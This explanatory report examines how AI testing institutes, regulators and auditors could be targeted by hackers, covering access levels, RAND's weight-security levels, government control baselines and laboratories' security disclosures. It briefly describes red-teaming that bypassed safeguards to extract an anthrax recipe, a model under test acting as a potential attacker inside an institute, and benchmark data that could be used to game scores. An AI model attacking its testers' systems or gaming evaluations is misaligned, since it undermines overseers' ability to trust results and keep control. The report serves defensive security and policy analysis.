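# Government AI Regulators and Testing Institutes as Targets for Hackers

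## What AI testing bodies and regulators hold, and who might steal it

AI oversight bodies are organisations, separate from the AI companies, that test frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) or check how the companies manage those models' risks. Their work requires material that is not public, such as unreleased models, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and company documents on training and security. Spies and criminals want much of the same material. The security of a frontier model therefore depends partly on how well these bodies protect what they receive, and they may not protect it as well as the companies do.

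### Testing institutes, regulators and auditors

A testing institute is a government body that measures what AI models can do. The British government announced its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The institute has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology firms, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has no regulatory power, so companies give it access voluntarily. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

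Regulators have legal powers to obtain information. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, can demand documents and access that a testing institute has to ask for.

Auditors are mostly private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines their job as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It recommends giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. Demand for such firms is growing, and each new auditor is another organisation from which hackers could steal this information. In late September 2026 the heads of six companies, including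 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). By December they had promised to hire those auditors before the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

### What CAISI agreed with the laboratories

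On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, bringing the total to five laboratories (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

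Under the agreements, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because if a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. A model without refusals is also the version a criminal would most like to use. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, meaning networks and rooms approved for state secrets. Evaluators from across government may take part, with regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. An intruder who wants a particular test result may therefore be able to target the staff and computers of more than one agency.

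More agencies became involved in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This access is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a threshold set by a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

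Outsiders cannot easily check what "appropriate" means in practice. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, although OpenAI's chief executive said his company had already submitted its Astra model for review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot judge how well the participating agencies protect what they receive.

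### Access is not custody

Custody means holding a copy of the material on one's own systems. A tester can do a great deal without custody, so the access described so far doesn't show that governments have copies of the models.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the tester sends questions to the model and reads the answers. This can include a "helpful-only" version that never went through training to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw written reasoning, and a switch to turn off the safety filters.
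- **Grey-box access:** the tester also sees some of the machinery, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word fragment, or some of the internal values it computes along the way. The tester may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the tester's choosing.
- **White-box access:** the tester can view and change the model's internal states in full, inspect the safety filters separately, and fine-tune towards any objective.

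Deeper access to a model lets testers find more, but it also exposes more about the model. A grey-box tester may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access raises the chance of recovering internal parameters. A helpful-only model with its filters off is dangerous even with black-box access, which lets the tester query the model but not see its internals.

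Testers can have any of these levels of access without the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, leaving the developer. They can work through an application programming interface (API), which carries their requests to the developer's servers and returns the results. Charnock and colleagues note that this can work even for white-box methods, and that testers can also work on the developer's premises. However, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three labels but define white-box access as full access to weights, architecture and training data. Only the detailed terms of an agreement would show whether "white-box access" includes a copy of the model.

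Sharing a model with outsiders has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and the copies could not be recalled. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure.

The May announcement does not establish whether any government institute holds the weights of a closed model, one whose developer has not published them, because NIST did not state who hosts the models during a test. In classified tests, a network separated from the internet cannot connect to a developer's ordinary servers, so the model presumably runs on machines inside the secure environment. Those machines could belong to the government, the developer or a cloud company, and who holds the weights depends on which. Any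 claim that an institute holds closed weights, or that none does, needs a document to support it.

### Five classes of material

**Model weights** are the most valuable target. A thief who copies them and has the hardware can run the model indefinitely, fine-tune away any remaining safeguards, and ignore any attempt by the developer to cut off service. The research institute RAND proposed its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, with weights in mind. As noted above, it has not been shown that government overseers hold the weights of closed models. Anyone can download the weights of open models, so there is no need to steal them.

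**Live access credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a tester into the developer's systems. A thief who obtains one can use the model as the tester does, perhaps before release and perhaps without safeguards. The access lasts until someone notices and revokes the credential, and in that time the thief can systematically collect the model's answers to train an imitation. Overseers that test through a developer's servers must hold some kind of credentials, though they do not publish the details. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from ordinary business software in which attackers in 2025 stole tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift chatbot, a trusted add-on, and used them to extract large volumes of customer data from Salesforce. They also warn about accounts that stay open after the authorised work has ended. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that disable themselves,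 which should suit AI testing because tests are short. For example, AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

**Evaluation data** covers test questions, transcripts and results. Institutes certainly hold this material, because they produce it. The New York Times watched an AISI team extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts, and agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and keeps much of its research private. A thief would get working methods for bypassing safeguards, along with some of the dangerous information those safeguards were meant to block. AISI reports the bypasses to developers, who try to fix them, but a correct recipe for a pathogen would still be correct after a fix.

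Test questions are also worth stealing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which came out of a partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI. Scale's head of policy stressed that the data is "held out", meaning that no model has seen it. A developer who obtained such questions could train a model on them to raise or lower its score without changing what it can really do, and the government would then be relying on misleading results.

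**Confidential filings** are the non-public documents that a developer gives an overseer, such as risk assessments and security plans. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, these filings include how a company selects its training data, full internal test reports, the prompts it uses to attack its own safeguards, and its rules on which employees may access what. A rival could copy the methods. A hacker would care more about the security details, which would help in planning the next break-in. Regulators and auditors need filings to do their work, but how much they receive varies widely. The New York Times found that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

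**Staff knowledge** can be stolen without breaking into a server. An evaluator who has spent months on several companies' models knows which tricks work, which safeguards are weak and roughly how each company builds its systems, and a foreign service can recruit, bribe or threaten that person. Charnock and colleagues raise the related risk that evaluators unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one company to the next. Every overseer has staff with such knowledge, and turnover spreads it. CAISSI has lost staff and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior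 CAISSI officials. None of this is evidence of a leak, but it does mean that some of the people who know the secrets will leave the building whose security was checked. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

### Who would want it

Hurel and colleagues give the most systematic account of attackers, based on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Their study had Google's support and did not cover government regulators, so its findings apply to testing institutes by analogy, though a stolen password works the same way at any organization.

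Foreign intelligence services are listed under every deliberate threat in the scheme, from the theft of weights to the slow reconstruction of a training method. They have the patience to collect material, such as filings and test transcripts, that is useful only in combination. Criminals have narrower interests. They can make money from a working credential for a model that will write malicious software, but probably not from an essay on training data.

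Rival firms want to catch up cheaply. In 2025, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to imitate its models, a technique that needs no break-in. Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to gain. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputing centres, in an alleged plan involving Chinese companies. Both cases concern AI developers, so they show what rivals and insiders want but not how often they would seek it from a regulator or testing body.

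The least familiar attacker is the model under test. Hurel and colleagues treat model misbehaviour separately, because it arises from a model's training or architecture and no outside party has to cause it, and they mostly set it aside. A testing institute can't set it aside as easily. AISI's tests include a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete it much faster. The Associated Press notes that AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own models had been involved in cyberattacks. An institute that gives such a model tools, removes its safeguards and runs it near its own files has deliberately let a capable potential attacker inside. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well the test environment isolates the model from everything else.

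### Three competing answers

One view is that overseers are easier to steal from than the laboratories, and that thieves will go wherever security is weakest because any copy will do. This is right only if an overseer holds something worth taking and protects that particular item less well than the developer does. Breach reports, government audits and a 2026 incident at AISI bear on the second condition. Poor email security, for example, makes a government agency an easier route to a model only if an attacker can reach the model through the email system.

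Others would argue that states protect secrets better than companies can, which is persuasive for work done inside a classified environment. States have classified networks, vetted staff and intelligence agencies to warn them of an attack. Some of this already reaches AI testing. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA is central to the American framework. The argument is much less persuasive for a civilian regulator's document store or a small private auditor, since the NSA's existence protects neither.

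Hacking an overseer matters less if the overseer holds little. An institute that reaches models through the developer's servers, for a few days at a time, and never learns how the developer trained them has no weights to lose and few filings. It would still hold credentials, evaluation data and what its employees know. But nearly everyone who wants better oversight wants overseers to see more. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access catches dangerous abilities that black-box tests miss, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to open more non-public information to auditors in the near term. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already commits its signatories to give outside evaluators, where appropriate, access to model internals and to versions without safeguards. If that advice prevails, overseers will have more worth stealing, even if the weights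 stay with the developers.

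## Written standards: government security baselines and the levels proposed for model weights

US and British officials protect new computer systems by following written standards, most of which are older than frontier AI. In 2024, RAND proposed five Security Levels for AI laboratories to use in protecting model weights. Government standards are mostly based on the harm a breach would cause, whereas RAND's levels are based on the attackers a system should withstand, so a rating on one scale does not translate directly into a rating on the other.

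### How a US agency chooses its controls

A federal agency begins with FIPS 199, a standard that NIST issued in 2004. Officials rate the harm that would result if a system lost confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the data improperly) or availability (authorised users can reach the data when they need them). Each rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, a rule known as the high-water mark.

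A testing institute might keep a server of transcripts in which a model gives usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Officials might rate confidentiality high, because a leak could help someone kill people. They might rate integrity moderate, because altered results could mislead policymakers, and availability low, because the testers could wait a few days for their files. The high confidentiality rating alone would make the server a high-impact system.

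That rating determines which safeguards, or controls, the system needs from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, one for each level of impact. Under the current fifth revision, the Low baseline has 149 controls, Moderate has 287 and High has 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally that includes optional additions NIST calls enhancements. If the officials in the example had judged a leak of the transcripts serious rather than severe, their server would need 83 fewer controls. Agencies rate their own systems, and FIPS 199 contains no guidance on how bad a leak of dangerous AI test results would be.

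NIST is writing additions for AI, which it calls overlays. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and had got as far as an annotated outline for one overlay by early 2026. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation has already implemented the Moderate baseline, although NIST asked readers whether that assumption was right. Moderate would be a low starting point for an institute that stores transcripts about pathogens.

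Agencies also rent computing from cloud companies. Those services go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which spares each agency from checking the same provider again. FedRAMP adds to NIST's baselines. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. For some low-risk software services, assessors test only 66 controls and the provider vouches for the other 90.

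The paperwork for an authorisation includes a security plan, an assessor's report and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists weaknesses the provider still has to fix, so a cloud service can be authorised while it has known weaknesses. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023) leaves the whole "program management" family of controls, including the one for a dedicated insider-threat programme, to the agency that uses the service. The High baseline addresses insider threats in some controls, such as staff training, but the agency has to find out for itself whether the cloud company runs a full programme.

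According to Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*, when FedRAMP revised its baselines, it scored each control on how well it prevents, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real intruders operate. The scores show which techniques a control helps against, but not whether the finished system would hold out against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

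### Enhanced requirements and classified systems

NIST comes closer to naming an attacker in its rules for contractors. SP 800-171 covers sensitive but not secret government information on contractors' computers. A supplement published in 2021, SP 800-172, adds 35 enhanced requirements for information likely to attract an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-funded group that keeps trying. NIST assumes that such a group will sometimes get in, so the requirements also aim to limit the damage. They include two-person approval for critical operations and an active search for intruders already inside. CMMC, the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, adopted 24 of the 35 for its top tier in a 2024 rule. A private AI auditor would have to meet these requirements only if a government contract required it.

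Systems that carry state secrets follow separate rules, including the instruction CNSSI 1253, which keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of applying the highest to all three. The Defense Department's category for cloud services with data classified SECRET is Impact Level 6 (IL6). According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online guide to controls for AI developers, IL6 combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information and additional military requirements.

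Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence material must meet a directive called ICD 705. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) summarise its main requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* because they want AI companies to adopt many of them. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Shielding, known by the code name TEMPEST, keeps equipment from giving off signals that someone outside could read. Guards must arrive within five minutes of an alarm if secret material is lying open in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Thiergart and colleagues think the directive may need an update for AI data centres.

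The rules for people are just as demanding. Staff in classified environments need security clearances, and Executive Order 13587 requires organisations that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes. FedRAMP, by contrast, does not assess such programmes for ordinary cloud services.

### The British equivalents

British government information is classified as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most of it is OFFICIAL, and material in that class that needs more care is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The 2018 edition of the Cabinet Office's classification policy described OFFICIAL systems as facing roughly the same threats as a large private company, such as competent individual hackers, pressure groups and most criminals. It acknowledged that foreign intelligence services might also target this material, but said the government had decided not to pay for controls that would assure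 protection against them. SECRET systems had to withstand determined and well-resourced attackers, including some states.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so these classes apply to its work, and the class its staff choose greatly affects how well material is protected. A transcript stored as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, for example, has by design no assured defence against the foreign intelligence services that would most want it.

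Classification determines how departments should protect information, and GovAssure, a scheme the Cabinet Office launched in April 2023, checks whether they do. A department identifies its critical systems and assesses them against either the "baseline" or the "enhanced" profile of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of security outcomes from the National Cyber Security Centre. An independent reviewer then examines the department's answers. This is a stronger check than self-assessment alone, but it covers only the systems a department puts forward. Results across government have been poor, and auditors have criticised them.

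### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) divided attackers into five classes and defined one Security Level to match each of them:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs, including hobbyists and people who send the same attack to huge numbers of targets.
- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy victims and will put only moderate effort into any one of them.
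- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable nations can carry out more than 100 of these a year.
- **SL5** should stop most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues compare one to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

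RAND based the scale mainly on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion), including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It also catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. RAND included most of these because it found real attacks that had used them. It included a few others, mostly specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, and a few more because several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

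The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming that the victim was an average technology company. If a route scored above 1 for a class, RAND placed the defence against it at the level matching that class or lower. Eight of the 38 routes were feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss them.

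Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed compromises, and RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. **SL3** is the first to deal with insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. It requires the developer to keep the weights in a few central places and make staff work with them through software that resists copying. Anyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months, and no more than 20 people can make copies. An elite outside team tests the system by attacking it with full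 knowledge of its design and an employee's credentials. The system must have two independent layers of security, each of which would hold if the other failed completely.

One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 can work even after an intruder gets in. Because weights are very large files, the developer can let researchers run any code they like on the machine that holds them while strictly limiting how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. A thief could compress the weights or steal only part of them, so RAND advises developers to allow for that when they set the limit.

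At **SL4** the limit moves from software into hardware and covers every connection. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take about 20 years. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup. Chips with confidential computing keep them encrypted in memory, so the computer's other software cannot read them. Staff with direct access go through a reliability programme like the one for people who handle American nuclear weapons. The security team has about 100 people or more.

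**SL5** adds a completely isolated network, armed guards, a rule that nobody works on the system alone, and the same protection as the most sensitive intelligence. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month, and several people must approve anything that does. The main difficulty is serving customers from such a network. RAND proposes doing this with sealed devices that can run a model but cannot release its weights, though it knew of no existing example.

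RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought some of the necessary technology might take around five years and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Progress since then has mostly been in writing standards. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. By 2028 or 2029, they want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Their first draft, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft reports that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and chip makers do not claim that their protections withstand physical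 attack.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards for frontier AI developers to keep attackers from tampering with models. The standards would have three levels, the upper two matching SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale. CAISI would help write these standards while its own systems remained under the general federal baselines.

### Outside testers under RAND's levels

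RAND wrote its levels for developers, but several of the measures would affect anyone who tests a developer's models. At SL3, a sufficiently capable model should have no separate access route that avoids the usual limits and monitoring. Testing institutes often ask for such a route because they need to test the model without its safeguards. At SL4, third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected setup around them. A developer that followed this literally could not place a copy of the weights on a government's classified network, however secure.

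These are benchmarks that RAND allows security teams to adapt, but there is a sound reason for their strictness. RAND's list of attack routes includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" and suppliers who have access to information. At SL3, a supplier with access to sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer. A thief could use an overseer's access in the same way as a supplier's, so it is hard to see why the rule should be looser for overseers.

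The SL5 draft would make outside testing even more awkward. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all incoming data in a separate area and screen it for attacks on the model, including prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. Testing institutes often use such prompts. Methods that examine a model's internals would have to run inside the most protected zone, where the draft forbids interactive programming and allows only code that the developer has tested and signed in advance. Testers who normally adjust their methods after each result would have to submit each change for approval. A developer could still admit testers under the draft, but it would need an agreed procedure for them, and the work would be slower.

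### Protecting what is in documents and conversations

Most of the material that overseers certainly hold is not model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers something much closer to what they hold, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because they replace computing power, and a stolen one can save a rival years of work. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

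An insight can be short enough to explain over lunch, and it exists in code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories, so the limits on outgoing data that protect weights do almost nothing to protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated approaches that target people, such as recruiting an employee or getting one to talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some of the leaks that worry them most happen when a researcher says too much at a conference, with no attacker involved.

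They propose five security levels for protecting insights from the same five attackers. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules on classifying documents, separate network zones and an insider-threat programme. Levels four and five involve shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. An organisation can reasonably set different levels for its weights and its insights, such as level four for weights and level two for insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

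The confidential filings described earlier are similar to these insights. A summary of how a company selects its training data, like a security plan, is a few pages long, and a person can read, remember and repeat it. An overseer that never handles a model's weights could still need the upper security levels proposed for insights to protect such documents from a foreign intelligence service.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central defence, which means splitting information up so that few people know all of it. This is difficult for an overseer because an auditor has to connect what a company's safety team reports with what its engineers do, and a government expert becomes useful partly by comparing several companies. An overseer can still assign each laboratory's files to different staff. That would prevent some comparisons, but it would limit the damage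 if one employee or account is compromised. Government may have an advantage, since intelligence agencies have worked in compartments for decades and already run the vetting that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to manage alone.

### A government cloud and a classified network against RAND's levels

RAND links the two kinds of standard in a few places. Its SL3 benchmark includes SP 800-171 and the top tier of CMMC, SL4 includes the FedRAMP High controls, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material. A FedRAMP High system does not necessarily meet SL4, because the FedRAMP controls are only one item on a long SL4 list.

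Thiergart and colleagues plan a detailed mapping between SL5 and the government baselines, but their first draft does not include it. The placements below are therefore based on an analysis of the written requirements, not an official mapping. The cloud system is unclassified and meets FedRAMP High. The classified network carries SECRET or higher material in an approved building, though real classified networks vary.

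| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | High-baseline cloud | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Few central copies, reached through restricted software | Separate setup with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Completely isolated network | Connected to the internet behind monitored boundaries: about SL3 | Separate from the internet: close to SL5, but without a fixed limit on outgoing data |
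| Hardware | Machines reserved for weights | Confidential computing and audited devices | Formally verified key parts | Commercial cloud machines: about SL3 if reserved for one customer | Shielded rooms and approved encryption around commercial chips: SL5 for the room, below SL4 for the chips |
| Insider vetting | Regular screening and an insider-threat programme | Reliability programme for people with access to weights | Nobody works alone | Staff screening, with the full programme left to the agency: below SL3 | Clearances and a compulsory insider-threat programme: about SL4 |
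| Supply chain | Suppliers about as secure as the developer | Approved software only, with a verified build process | Built in-house or by extremely reliable sources | Supplier reviews and checks for counterfeit parts: partway to SL3 | Stricter purchasing, but still many commercial products: SL3 to SL4 |
| Outside attack testing | Elite team with inside knowledge and credentials | Team with experience of foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to extract weights | Constant search for unknown flaws | Independent tests, with no set standard for the attackers' skill: SL2 to SL3 | Expert government teams exist, but not every network faces one: up to SL4 |

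On this reading, the High-baseline cloud provides roughly SL3 security, with a gap in its protection against insiders. That should be adequate against most criminals. It would not be safe for weights that a foreign intelligence service wanted, and it would be questionable for transcripts or filings that interested such a service as much.

The classified network does better at isolating systems and vetting people, where governments have long experience. Thiergart and colleagues support this indirectly: they call their own five-tier vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and they leave open whether any private scheme can be good enough for SL5. The network's weak point is hardware, because a government has to buy the same AI chips as everyone else. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a network with excellent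 vetting and ordinary chips would not reach SL4 overall. Thiergart and colleagues also add requirements to IL6 to reach SL5, which suggests they do not consider an ordinary SECRET cloud sufficient.

A testing institute has an advantage that the table leaves out, because it has no customers. RAND is pessimistic about SL5 largely because it is hard to protect a model that must also answer customers over the internet. An institute could run a single copy on a machine with no outside connection, for a few weeks, with a handful of people in the room, and then erase the copy. Much of the specialised hardware at SL4 and SL5 would matter less there, because it mainly lets a protected model communicate safely with the outside. A government with a suitable building could plausibly protect a temporary offline copy better than a laboratory protects the model it sells. The comparison is much less favourable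 for civilian regulators and private auditors, whose work consists of reading documents on connected office computers.

These placements compare written requirements, not how well real systems meet them. An agency can satisfy a list of controls without knowing which attackers those controls would stop. A Security Level is defined by the attacker a system should stop, but that is only a goal, and experts disagree about whether RAND's measures would achieve it at the top of the scale. Classified systems have failed despite strict rules. Ana Montes, who held a clearance, spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. In 2008, malicious software spread through the US military's classified networks, which had no direct connection to the internet, after someone plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop.

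## Disclosures: what is known of security at the AI laboratories

An overseer's security should be compared with AI companies' actual security, which may differ from the levels RAND thinks they should reach. The companies describe their security in safety frameworks (policies for managing severe risks), in reports on particular models and, occasionally, in incident reports. Anthropic, whose disclosures are unusually detailed, says it could not reliably stop a foreign intelligence service that set out to steal its models, and it believes no other frontier developer could either.

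### The attackers each company plans for

Since May 2025 Anthropic has kept its most capable models under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 and explained them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's similarly named SL3.

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said ASL-3 should stop theft by cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term covers any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 aims lower than SL3 on insiders.

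Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and a widely shared way around the safeguards would cause that more easily than theft would. By this reasoning, a few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference to the risk. The argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it does not address theft by a foreign government, which would need only one copy.

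A critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop corporate spies but does not have to stop sophisticated insiders, so whether Anthropic keeps its promise may depend on which of these a cloud company's engineer counts as.

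The February report describes ten security controls. Several resemble RAND's suggestions, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Staff devices run only approved software, and a stolen password should not work from outside approved network locations. Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, the public version lists the same kinds of control but blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

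In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. It does not promise to reach SL4 itself. If its own models reach the biological weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the AI research threshold, it promises research into stronger security and much closer monitoring of its own development work. The company argues that it cannot commit to the higher standard alone while its competitors do less.

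OpenAI bases its security requirements on how dangerous a model is. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required controls such as layered defences and strict access management for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" models, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model for hacking, because it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). That list does not specify which attackers the measures should stop, so they cannot be placed on RAND's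 scale.

The other three companies made very different promises in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's September version recommended that the whole field adopt about SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. xAI claimed in August that its security was enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Meta promised in February to protect its most dangerous models from hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta decides how much security is worth paying for.

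These claims set a lower standard for overseers than SL5 would. An institute that could reliably stop organised criminals and corporate spies would match what Anthropic and xAI claim, and one that could also stop a targeted operation by a major state would exceed those claims.

Anthropic has let closed models run in classified environments with government-grade protection, even though it did not monitor how people used them there. Its February report lists versions called Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance and works on an accredited network. This doesn't show that any testing institute holds the weights, since Amazon runs the clouds.

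### What the EU code requires

A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a safety framework. Under the final code of July 2025, each signatory is to set a "security goal" naming the attackers its protections should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The code also lists measures such as controls on access to weights, protection against insider threats and independent security reviews.

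The code lets each signatory choose its own security goal, based on what its models can do now and what it expects them to do, instead of requiring one of RAND's levels. The AI Office can then question the choice. Two signatories with similar models could therefore prepare for different attackers. The requirement still has some value because a company must say which attackers its controls are meant to stop, and can't just list the controls. A company that excluded all insiders would also have difficulty justifying that under the code.

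### Outside gradings

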